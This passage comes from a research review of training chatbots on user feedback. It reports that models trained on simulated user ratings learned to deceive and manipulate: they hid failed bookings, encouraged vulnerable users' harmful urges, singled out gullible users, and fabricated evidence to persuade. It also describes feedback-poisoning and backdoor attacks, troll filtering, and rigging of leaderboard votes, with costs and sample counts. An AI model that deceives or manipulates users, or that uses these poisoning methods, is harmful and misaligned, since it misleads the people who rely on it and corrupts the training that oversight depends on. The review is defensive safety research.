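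Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want beyond what they ask for, which is a problem when the instructions are already clear. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If a company trains its model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. When the researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, it judged that only 47.9% should.

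### Why other experiments found larger gains

Jin and colleagues also had a model rewrite answers in response to complaints, but got much better results. They trained a small Llama model to prefer each rewritten answer to the original, and gave it a summary of the user's preferences based on earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. Llama won 31.3% of the time before training and 54.9% after it. When the rewrites ignored the complaints, Llama still won 47.3% after training, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on the complaints. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

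Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain fell from about 23 percentage points to 2.5. Filtering can remove unreasonable complaints, but which complaints remain then depends on the reward model. If that model favours agreement, as many public reward models do in some cases, filtering could preserve the feedback that makes dialogue agents sycophantic.

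Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, but kept the users' messages. The users' complaints therefore referred to answers that were no longer in the data. Some complaints, such as a request for more detail, would still apply, but a complaint about a specific error might not.

Other methods have produced smaller gains. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train a Llama model that was already good at conversation, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained models directly on follow-ups from about 14,000 WildChat conversations, without first labelling messages as praise or complaints. One model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3%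 to 51.9%. A smaller model's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding problems.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated user feedback because automated judges often can't detect the improvements it brings. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it.

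A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. Even when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect with their reward model, which preferred the answers based on complaints 48% of the time when it could see the complaint and 19% when it couldn't.

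However, the evidence that the revisions fixed real users' problems is weak. A language model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only slightly with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a separate test, in which the researchers put errors into good answers and generated accurate complaints about them. Seeing the complaint also raised the success rate in that test, from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

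User complaints are useful when they are right but riskier when they are wrong. If a user insists that muscle turns into fat, revising the answer to agree addresses the complaint but makes the answer worse. The benchmarks in these training experiments mostly measure helpfulness, reasoning and instruction following, so a model could score higher on them while becoming more sycophantic.

### Thumbs ratings of disempowering conversations

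Anthropic can study thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings together with the conversations they came from. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude conversations to study disempowerment, which occurs when talking to an AI leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three types:

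- **Reality distortion.** Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** A user might ask whether their partner is "toxic" and accept Claude's verdict.
- **Action distortion.** A user might have Claude write their messages to a romantic interest and send them word for word.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each type on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

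Severe potential for distortion was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Reality distortion potential most often came from sycophantic validation, which users typically asked for and then built on. Outright fabrication was a less common source.

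To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate for such conversations with the rate across the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the user had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

| Type of distortion | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs of an actual effect |
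|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than other conversations. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't just reflect differences between them, such as programmers rating broken code harshly. It also fits the controlled experiments in which people preferred advice that approved of their behaviour. But a conversation with the potential for harm isn't necessarily harmful, and some of these users may have had good reason to be pleased.

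Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent, or said they should have trusted their intuition. The method partly explains this reversal, because the classifier used regret as one of the signs that a user had been affected. A user who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would be less likely to count. The finding for value judgements may also rest on very few cases, since the researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in the 1.5 million conversations from December.

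Reality distortion was the exception. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them even after acting on them, and their ratings stayed above the baseline. Training on these ratings would discourage some of the harm that users recognise, but it would also reward harm that they don't notice.

The study can't show that validation caused the higher ratings. Nobody randomly assigned users to receive it, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we don't know how the same person would have rated a more critical answer. People who seek validation might be more generous raters.

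The ratings also come only from people who chose to rate. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes this problem by separating whether a user likes a response from whether they act on that feeling, since logs record only the combination. Anthropic notes that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and that very good and very bad experiences are probably over-represented. Ratings can also miss regret, because someone whose relationship suffers a week later may never return to change their rating.

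The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A feedback loop might produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have had fewer basic errors to complain about as models improved, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues note that it continued over several months, so the releases alone can't explain it.

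The researchers also tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons, favours disempowering answers. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 synthetic prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model chooses the highest-scoring of N responses. Increasing N barely changed how often the chosen answers were disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't share the strong bias that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it didn't make disempowering answers much less common either.

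## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

The Claude ratings suggest that user feedback can reward harmful validation, but they can't show what a model would learn from that feedback. To test this, Williams and colleagues trained models over many rounds, with other language models playing the users.

The researchers looked for feedback gaming of any kind, not only sycophancy. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which a model changes users' preferences more deeply and lastingly. A model can game feedback without changing users, as long as they sometimes reward things that are bad for them.

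### A feedback loop with artificial users

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. In each round, the model held conversations of one or two turns, and a second language model rated its messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, then used the new version in the next round. Training continued until the ratings levelled off.

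In this loop, one conversation in eight got a label, far more than in a real loop. The researchers had found that language models were very bad at imitating how real users rate only occasionally. Because the simulated users rated everything, the experiment leaves out the self-selection that distorts real ratings.

The choice of KTO probably wasn't crucial. In early tests, the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations and got similar results, though learning was slower and less reliable.

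### What the model learned

The experiments covered four settings with 28 variants in total, such as gambling, smoking or hotel reservations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model being trained never saw the same one twice.

| Setting | Situation | Variants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels a strong urge to do something harmful | 12 | To encourage the urge |
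| Booking help | The booking system fails, and the user can't see the error | 4 | To hide the failure |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | 8 | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals their political views | 4 | To agree, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded these behaviours. The original model rarely behaved harmfully, except in some of the advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four settings, and its behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

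In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of stealing medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid getting caught.

In the booking setting, users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted an error. The model learned instead to say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it hadn't yet tried to book, or question whether the user should make the trip.

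The advice setting differed slightly because its users hadn't decided whether to take a risky action. If they took it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model could therefore get higher ratings by influencing their decision than by agreeing with what they already wanted. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the action.

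The researchers never showed the safety-trained model examples of these strategies, so it could learn them only from random variation in its own replies. It could do this gradually, without starting from an outright endorsement of theft. A slightly more accommodating reply could earn a slightly higher rating, and training on it would make the next round's replies a little more accommodating. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up such small differences.

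### Why a model would target 2% of users

Most users would plausibly reward a false booking confirmation, because they can't see the error. It is much less plausible that most people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful validation, and others, who didn't. The model also received notes about each user, presented as its memory of them. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

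Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one example, a model trained with 10% gameable users responded to two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. It told the dependent version to take a small dose, but helped the other version plan how to get through the week without the drug.

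Simple arithmetic explains why training favours this. Let *q* be the share of gameable users. Suppose harmful validation raises a gameable user's rating by *g* points and lowers anyone else's by *l* points. Compared with a model that never gives harmful validation, the average rating changes by

*q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *l* if the model validates everyone, and

*q* × *g* if it validates only the gameable users.

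The second quantity is positive however small *q* is. If *q* is 2% and both *g* and *l* are 4 points, validating everyone lowers the average rating by 3.84 points, while targeting raises it by 0.08. An A/B test based on average ratings would show a tiny improvement or no change.

Under the training objective, the best policy picks the highest-scoring reply to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user is gameable, that reply is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. In practice, a smaller group supplies fewer examples, so the model might learn more slowly, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect faded as the group shrank.

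This depends on the model being able to tell users apart. One concern was that a note calling someone gullible made this too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with gameable users making up half the population:

- **Clues in the message.** Without any notes, the model learned harmful behaviour even faster if the user's message made the difference fairly clear. When the clues were subtle, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed with two.
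- **Favourite colour.** The notes showed only that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this arbitrary cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.
- **No initial difference.** When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

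The last result would probably be different if gameable users were rare. If 20 of 1,000 users were gameable, the same rates would mean harmful replies to 15 gameable users and 196 others. If each harmful reply raised a gameable user's rating as much as it lowered another user's, the average rating would fall, so training should make the model more cautious. Targeting a very small group therefore requires good clues about who belongs to it, which an assistant with a memory of past conversations may well have.

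Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Here, ordinary training on feedback created the backdoor without an attacker planting it.

The researchers also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. In the methamphetamine example, it wrote that it needed to validate the man's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. They call this motivated reasoning, because the model seemed to justify whatever training had rewarded. But their instructions pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these examples are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

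### Safety data and filters

The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm, first by mixing in examples from HH-RLHF and another public dataset of people's preferences about helpful and safe answers. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. This is probably because few of them resembled a conversation with a dependent user in crisis, so the model could learn to behave safely in general and still make exceptions for such users.

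The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations selected for training and remove any in which the model had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried versions of this filter based on general instructions, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no single version worked best in all four settings.

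In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This may be worse in one respect, because someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking system was down, whereas a traveller with a false confirmation will eventually find out.

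The filter had access to the failed booking attempt, and its instructions classified hiding an error from the user as deception. It still missed much of the subtler steering, both in this setting and in the advice conversations.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. It removed most of the harmful examples, and the remaining conversations were much less harmful than the model's average output, but training on these borderline cases still taught the model to behave harmfully. If a filter removes every open endorsement of a bad idea, the best-rated examples left may be those that come closest to endorsing it. Using the vetoed replies as negative examples, much as Cursor's engineers did with broken commands, wasn't a reliable solution either.

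### Harm that standard tests missed

Existing tests may not catch such a model before release. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma, Tong and colleagues and on a standard test of toxic language. Most scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

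Mixing in safety data made the tests even more misleading, because it raised the scores without making the therapy model much less harmful. A company that relied on the tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

The harmful behaviour carried over to new variants of the same setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. The sycophancy tests cover quiz answers and feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions, which have little in common with a gambler asking for permission. They also contain no cues that a user is gameable, so there is no reason to expect a model that targets such users to behave differently on them.

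A language model could detect the more obvious harm by reading conversations like those used in training, but it would miss much of the subtle steering. Outside evaluators usually can't use this method because they don't have the training conversations.

### How realistic the simulation was

The main objection to the study is that its users were simulated and some of the situations were contrived. The booking system always failed. In the advice setting, harmful choices led to good experiences, and the simulated gameable users rewarded harmful validation far more predictably than real people would.

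Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Running the same experiment on real people would be expensive and could be unethical, since it might mean encouraging someone's addiction. As evidence that real people are vulnerable too, they cite Wen and colleagues' study, in which trained models misled human raters who had no personal stake in the answers.

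The reply is convincing for the therapy setting, where 2% of users being gameable was enough, but less so for the advice setting, where the researchers didn't test a small gameable minority. Real feedback would also be sparser and noisier, and companies usually combine it with other training signals. But a large company has far more conversations to learn from and may use stronger training methods.

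The researchers repeated the experiments with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour also increased substantially in all three. They spent less time tuning the training for these models, so more tuning could have produced larger increases.

When the researchers tried longer conversations, of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than with one or two turns. In theory, a model that learns from ratings over many turns has more opportunities to manipulate a user.

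### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company may also train a model to win over an audience instead of a single user. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds who chose between them.

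The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate the messages that the majority preferred. A second version of each also learned to predict the audience's comments. These second versions then beat the original models in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content:

| Task | Type of content | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
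|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate, for example, rose by 40%, from about 9 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 13. The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one case, the trained model changed a reported death toll of at least 78 to 80.

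Some of the paper's best-known figures combine results from different models. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the version of Llama that learned only from the audience's choices, whose misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7%. The deceptive marketing figure comes from the version that also learned from comments. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% increase in disinformation, come from a single model.

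The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by age, education and income instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons when the first audience was used, but in only 13 of 20 when the second was used. Treating populist rhetoric as a harm is debatable, since it can express views that voters hold.

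In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This shows that simulated customers can predict real customers' choices well. But fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so deception can explain little of the gain. El and Zou note that real users could check claims and punish fabrication, which their simulated audience couldn't do.

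### Later experiments

Later work supports the general finding that training on an audience's reactions can make a model less honest. But it hasn't repeated the test in which 2% of users were gameable on a leading model, so we don't know whether the strongest current models would also learn to target those users.

The closest replication found a much weaker effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, also had a small Llama model play a therapist and trained it on simulated users' satisfaction scores. Some of the users were "biased", meaning they wanted support for harmful ideas. The researchers then tested the model for deception in general by checking whether its answers contradicted its own beliefs or reasoning.

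The original model was deceptive 26.9% of the time. The rate was 27.9% after training with no biased users and 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the method, after training with 10% biased users. The percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so biased users added only about five deceptive answers. With 20% biased users, the rates were slightly lower than with 10%. The rate rose more clearly, to 36.5%, when all the users were biased and the model just imitated its best-rated conversations. Hu and colleagues trained the model only once and measured a different kind of behaviour, so their smaller effect doesn't contradict the original study.

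A stronger effect appeared when the reward was a change in someone's beliefs. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence provided. Training rewarded it for raising the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

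A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised a sceptical juror's estimate from 10% to 59% before training and to 96% after it. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do. Models trained on the sceptical juror fabricated evidence in nearly every trial, while those trained on a neutral juror did so in 73% of trials. People who are hard to persuade may therefore create a stronger incentive to deceive.

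Fabrication wasn't always deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the trained models were worse than the original models at recognising the false ones. Training them to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it but barely reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics.

Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Penalising those tactics directly cut their use by 55% to 72%, but also left the models less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty. The same language model applied the penalties and measured the results, so some of the measured reduction could come from tactics it failed to detect.

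Newer models can exploit a person's vulnerabilities when given a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money problems to push the goal. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

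These models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that user feedback would teach them to do the same. It does suggest that exploitation depends on the kind of vulnerability. Among nine open models given a plainly stated goal, a customer's money problems made exploitation 10.4 percentage points more likely than in matched conversations without them, and distress made it 6.7 points more likely. But the models were 3.4 points less likely to exploit customers who lacked knowledge than customers who were experts. This fits Williams and colleagues' suggestion that a model may start out more careful with people who seem easy to mislead, although training on ratings soon overcame that caution in their experiments.

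## Poisoning experiments: ratings given in bad faith

The gameable users in the last experiments rewarded harmful replies because they wanted to receive them. People who poison feedback are trying to change what the model tells everyone else, so they needn't want the replies they reward.

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot on purpose. The company released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

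It's unclear how much Tay learned from these users. According to PromptRiskDB, an online database of attacks on AI systems, Tay had a command that made it repeat anything a user said, and repeating a slur on command requires no learning. But the same entry reports that Tay later used such language unprompted with innocent users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise says Tay parroted users at first and later produced offensive remarks of its own. Microsoft had also advertised Tay as a bot that learns, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes its website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

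Tay therefore probably learned something from the attack. But Microsoft didn't name the vulnerability or explain how Tay used its conversations, so we can't tell how many of Tay's messages only repeated what users had typed. The attackers could also dictate Tay's words, which users can't do by pressing thumbs-up in a current chatbot.

### What the attacker controls

| The attacker controls | How they might get this control | Main obstacle |
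|---|---|---|
| Whole training examples | Publishing text that a company collects, or working for a contractor that writes examples | Filters that screen the text |
| Labels on existing examples | Working as an annotator, or tampering with a dataset | The responses are already fixed |
| Prompts and ratings | Opening an ordinary account | The model writes the responses |

Ordinary users have the least control, but anyone can become a user. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, describes how attackers without access to a company's internal systems could gradually shift a model's behaviour by repeatedly drawing out biased or ideological answers and giving them a thumbs-up.

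The security researcher Elie Bursztein reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that he had seen attackers use "feedback weaponization" against classifiers, which sort content into good and bad. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had done the same to a commercial chatbot, because companies keep ratings private and a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake. None of the experiments below attacked a live feedback system.

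### Rewarding only the unwanted answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could achieve with only prompts and ratings. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives an unwanted answer, then rewards only that answer.

The answer has to appear sometimes, because a user can't reward something the model never writes. But if it appeared every time, rewarding it would teach the model little, as the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the earlier formula implies.

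The researchers first checked that models would produce the unwanted answers. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 47%. Zephyr, another model of that size, included the unwanted answer in 68% of its responses.

They then built a dataset that imitated the attacker's logs, with thumbs-ups on the unwanted answers and thumbs-downs on normal ones. They mixed this with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr on the mixture, mostly using KTO. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned.

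The attacker tried to make the model believe in an invented animal, to spread false financial news, and to make the model write code that skips a standard security check. The model chose between an unwanted answer and a normal one in the forced-choice tests, and answered freely in the open tests. For comparison, the researchers trained the model on examples that an attacker with access to the training data could have written directly.

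| Attacker's control | Training method | Aim | Unwanted answer, forced choice | Unwanted answer, open test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examples | KTO | Invented animal | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and ratings | KTO | Invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | No clear effect |
| Prompts and ratings | KTO | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Prompts and ratings | DPO | Invented animal | 11% | 5% |

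The rise to 51% or 65% is large, because Zephyr chose the claim about the invented animal only 5% of the time before training. But 51% is close to what a model would score by picking at random between two options, so that result suggests that Zephyr no longer distinguished the false claim from the alternative, rather than that it had learned to prefer it. The result for false financial news was clearer, at 80.7%.

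The invented facts rarely appeared when the model answered freely. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false information in only 16% of open answers. The attacker who could write whole examples did far better with only 200. One likely reason is that the user-level attack rewards the false claim only in answers to unusual prompts, so the model may learn to make the claim mainly in response to those.

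Insecure code was much easier to encourage. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. Programmers often skip this security check in real code, so the model had probably seen many examples. Users may also miss the problem because the code still works.

The researchers call DPO's effect comparable to KTO's, but their numbers don't support this. It isn't clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either way it is far below the KTO results.

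*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that DPO limited an attack, even though the attacker could write the training pairs. The attacker tried to make models express negative opinions about AI whenever the topic came up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote for new prompts, possibly because DPO makes one response more likely relative to another, and the preferred response can still be unlikely overall.

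Zephyr still scored about 60% on a short test of general knowledge after it learned to favour the invented animal, so a company that relied on general tests would miss the attack. But the company would have defences that the experiment left out, such as filters and other training signals, and a single attacker would rarely supply a tenth of its feedback.

### Why the number of bad ratings can matter more than their share

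A small attack can change a model's behavior even when honest feedback far outnumbers the poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples.

They think the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about something else and doesn't counteract them. In a hypothetical case, a reward model scores each answer separately, and an attacker gives 200 thumbs-ups to a false claim about an obscure company. If nobody else asks about that company, the claim has 100% approval, whether the chatbot's operator has 2,000 ratings of other answers or 2 million.

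If 1,800 honest users also rated the claim and 10% of them approved, its approval would fall to 19%. Popular topics are therefore safer than obscure ones. In a real model, feedback on one topic also affects others, so ordinary ratings on other topics may offer some protection. The dilution test suggests this protection can be weak.

An attacker can also rate answers far more often than ordinary users do. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, ordinary users would have to receive about 200,000 answers to leave as many ratings as the attacker's 200.

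*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides more evidence that the absolute number matters, though in its experiments the attacker writes whole examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 weren't. The largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

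The same pattern held when existing models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Like an obscure topic, a trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary data, so training on that data does little to make the model unlearn the response. However, in a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, the effect slowly weakened with continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the rest of a realistic training process.

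The evidence on attackers who control only prompts and ratings comes from one small model and at most 10,000 ordinary examples. The test was forced-choice, and the same paper found much weaker effects when the model answered freely. The results give companies good reason not to rely on ordinary data to dilute malicious ratings, but they don't show that a few hundred such ratings could change a leading chatbot.

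### Telling trolls from helpful users

Since attackers have to leave many bad ratings, a company might catch them by looking at each user's ratings together. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta AI in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. In their benchmark, users submitted about ten messages each and labelled them as safe or unsafe. They then trained a classifier on 200 of these messages, half of them from trolls.

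To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the rest of the data and compared its predictions for that part with the users' labels. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, remove users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate for two kinds of troll. Label-flippers gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and always marked them safe.

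| Filter | Error with label-flippers | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% |

Against label-flippers, the combined filter came close to perfect removal. Removing only suspicious users worked less well because it also discarded the labels that trolls had got right. However, 46% of the examples the combined filter removed weren't troll examples. When all users were honest, the combined filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

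All these filters made the classifier worse when used against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because correctly labelled examples of such messages were lacking. The filters learned from the trolls' labels, so they had nothing to check them against. An attacker who rewards false claims on an obscure topic could create the same problem, because all the ratings on that topic would come from the attacker.

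Another test of the approach used 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Judging each message together with the user's other messages identified poor ones more accurately than judging it alone. The test covered what people wrote, not how they rated answers. Doing the same with ratings would be harder, because most people rate so rarely that a company would have few other ratings to compare, and an attacker could spread 200 ratings across 200 accounts.

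Instead of removing users, a company could give each one a trust weight. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns these weights and can give a negative one to someone who consistently prefers the worse option, so that their preferences count as evidence for the opposite. The paper warns that this could override legitimate minority views. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students disagreed with the majority every time, so a method like this might treat them as attackers and train the agent to do the opposite of what they wanted.

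### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Developers can also train reward models on the votes, as Wen and colleagues did, so rigged votes could affect training as well as rankings.

To rig the ranking, an attacker must first identify which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier could do this from the words in the answer, with over 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then simulated attacks using the site's past votes.

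Moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because that model appeared in only a small share of comparisons.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a more efficient strategy that could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. The strategy also rigs comparisons that don't include the target model, since these can change its rank by raising or lowering its rivals.

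The researchers who simulated the larger attacks also estimated their cost. If an attack takes *N* actions and each account can perform at most *m*, the total cost is

(*N*/*m*, rounded up) × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the classifier

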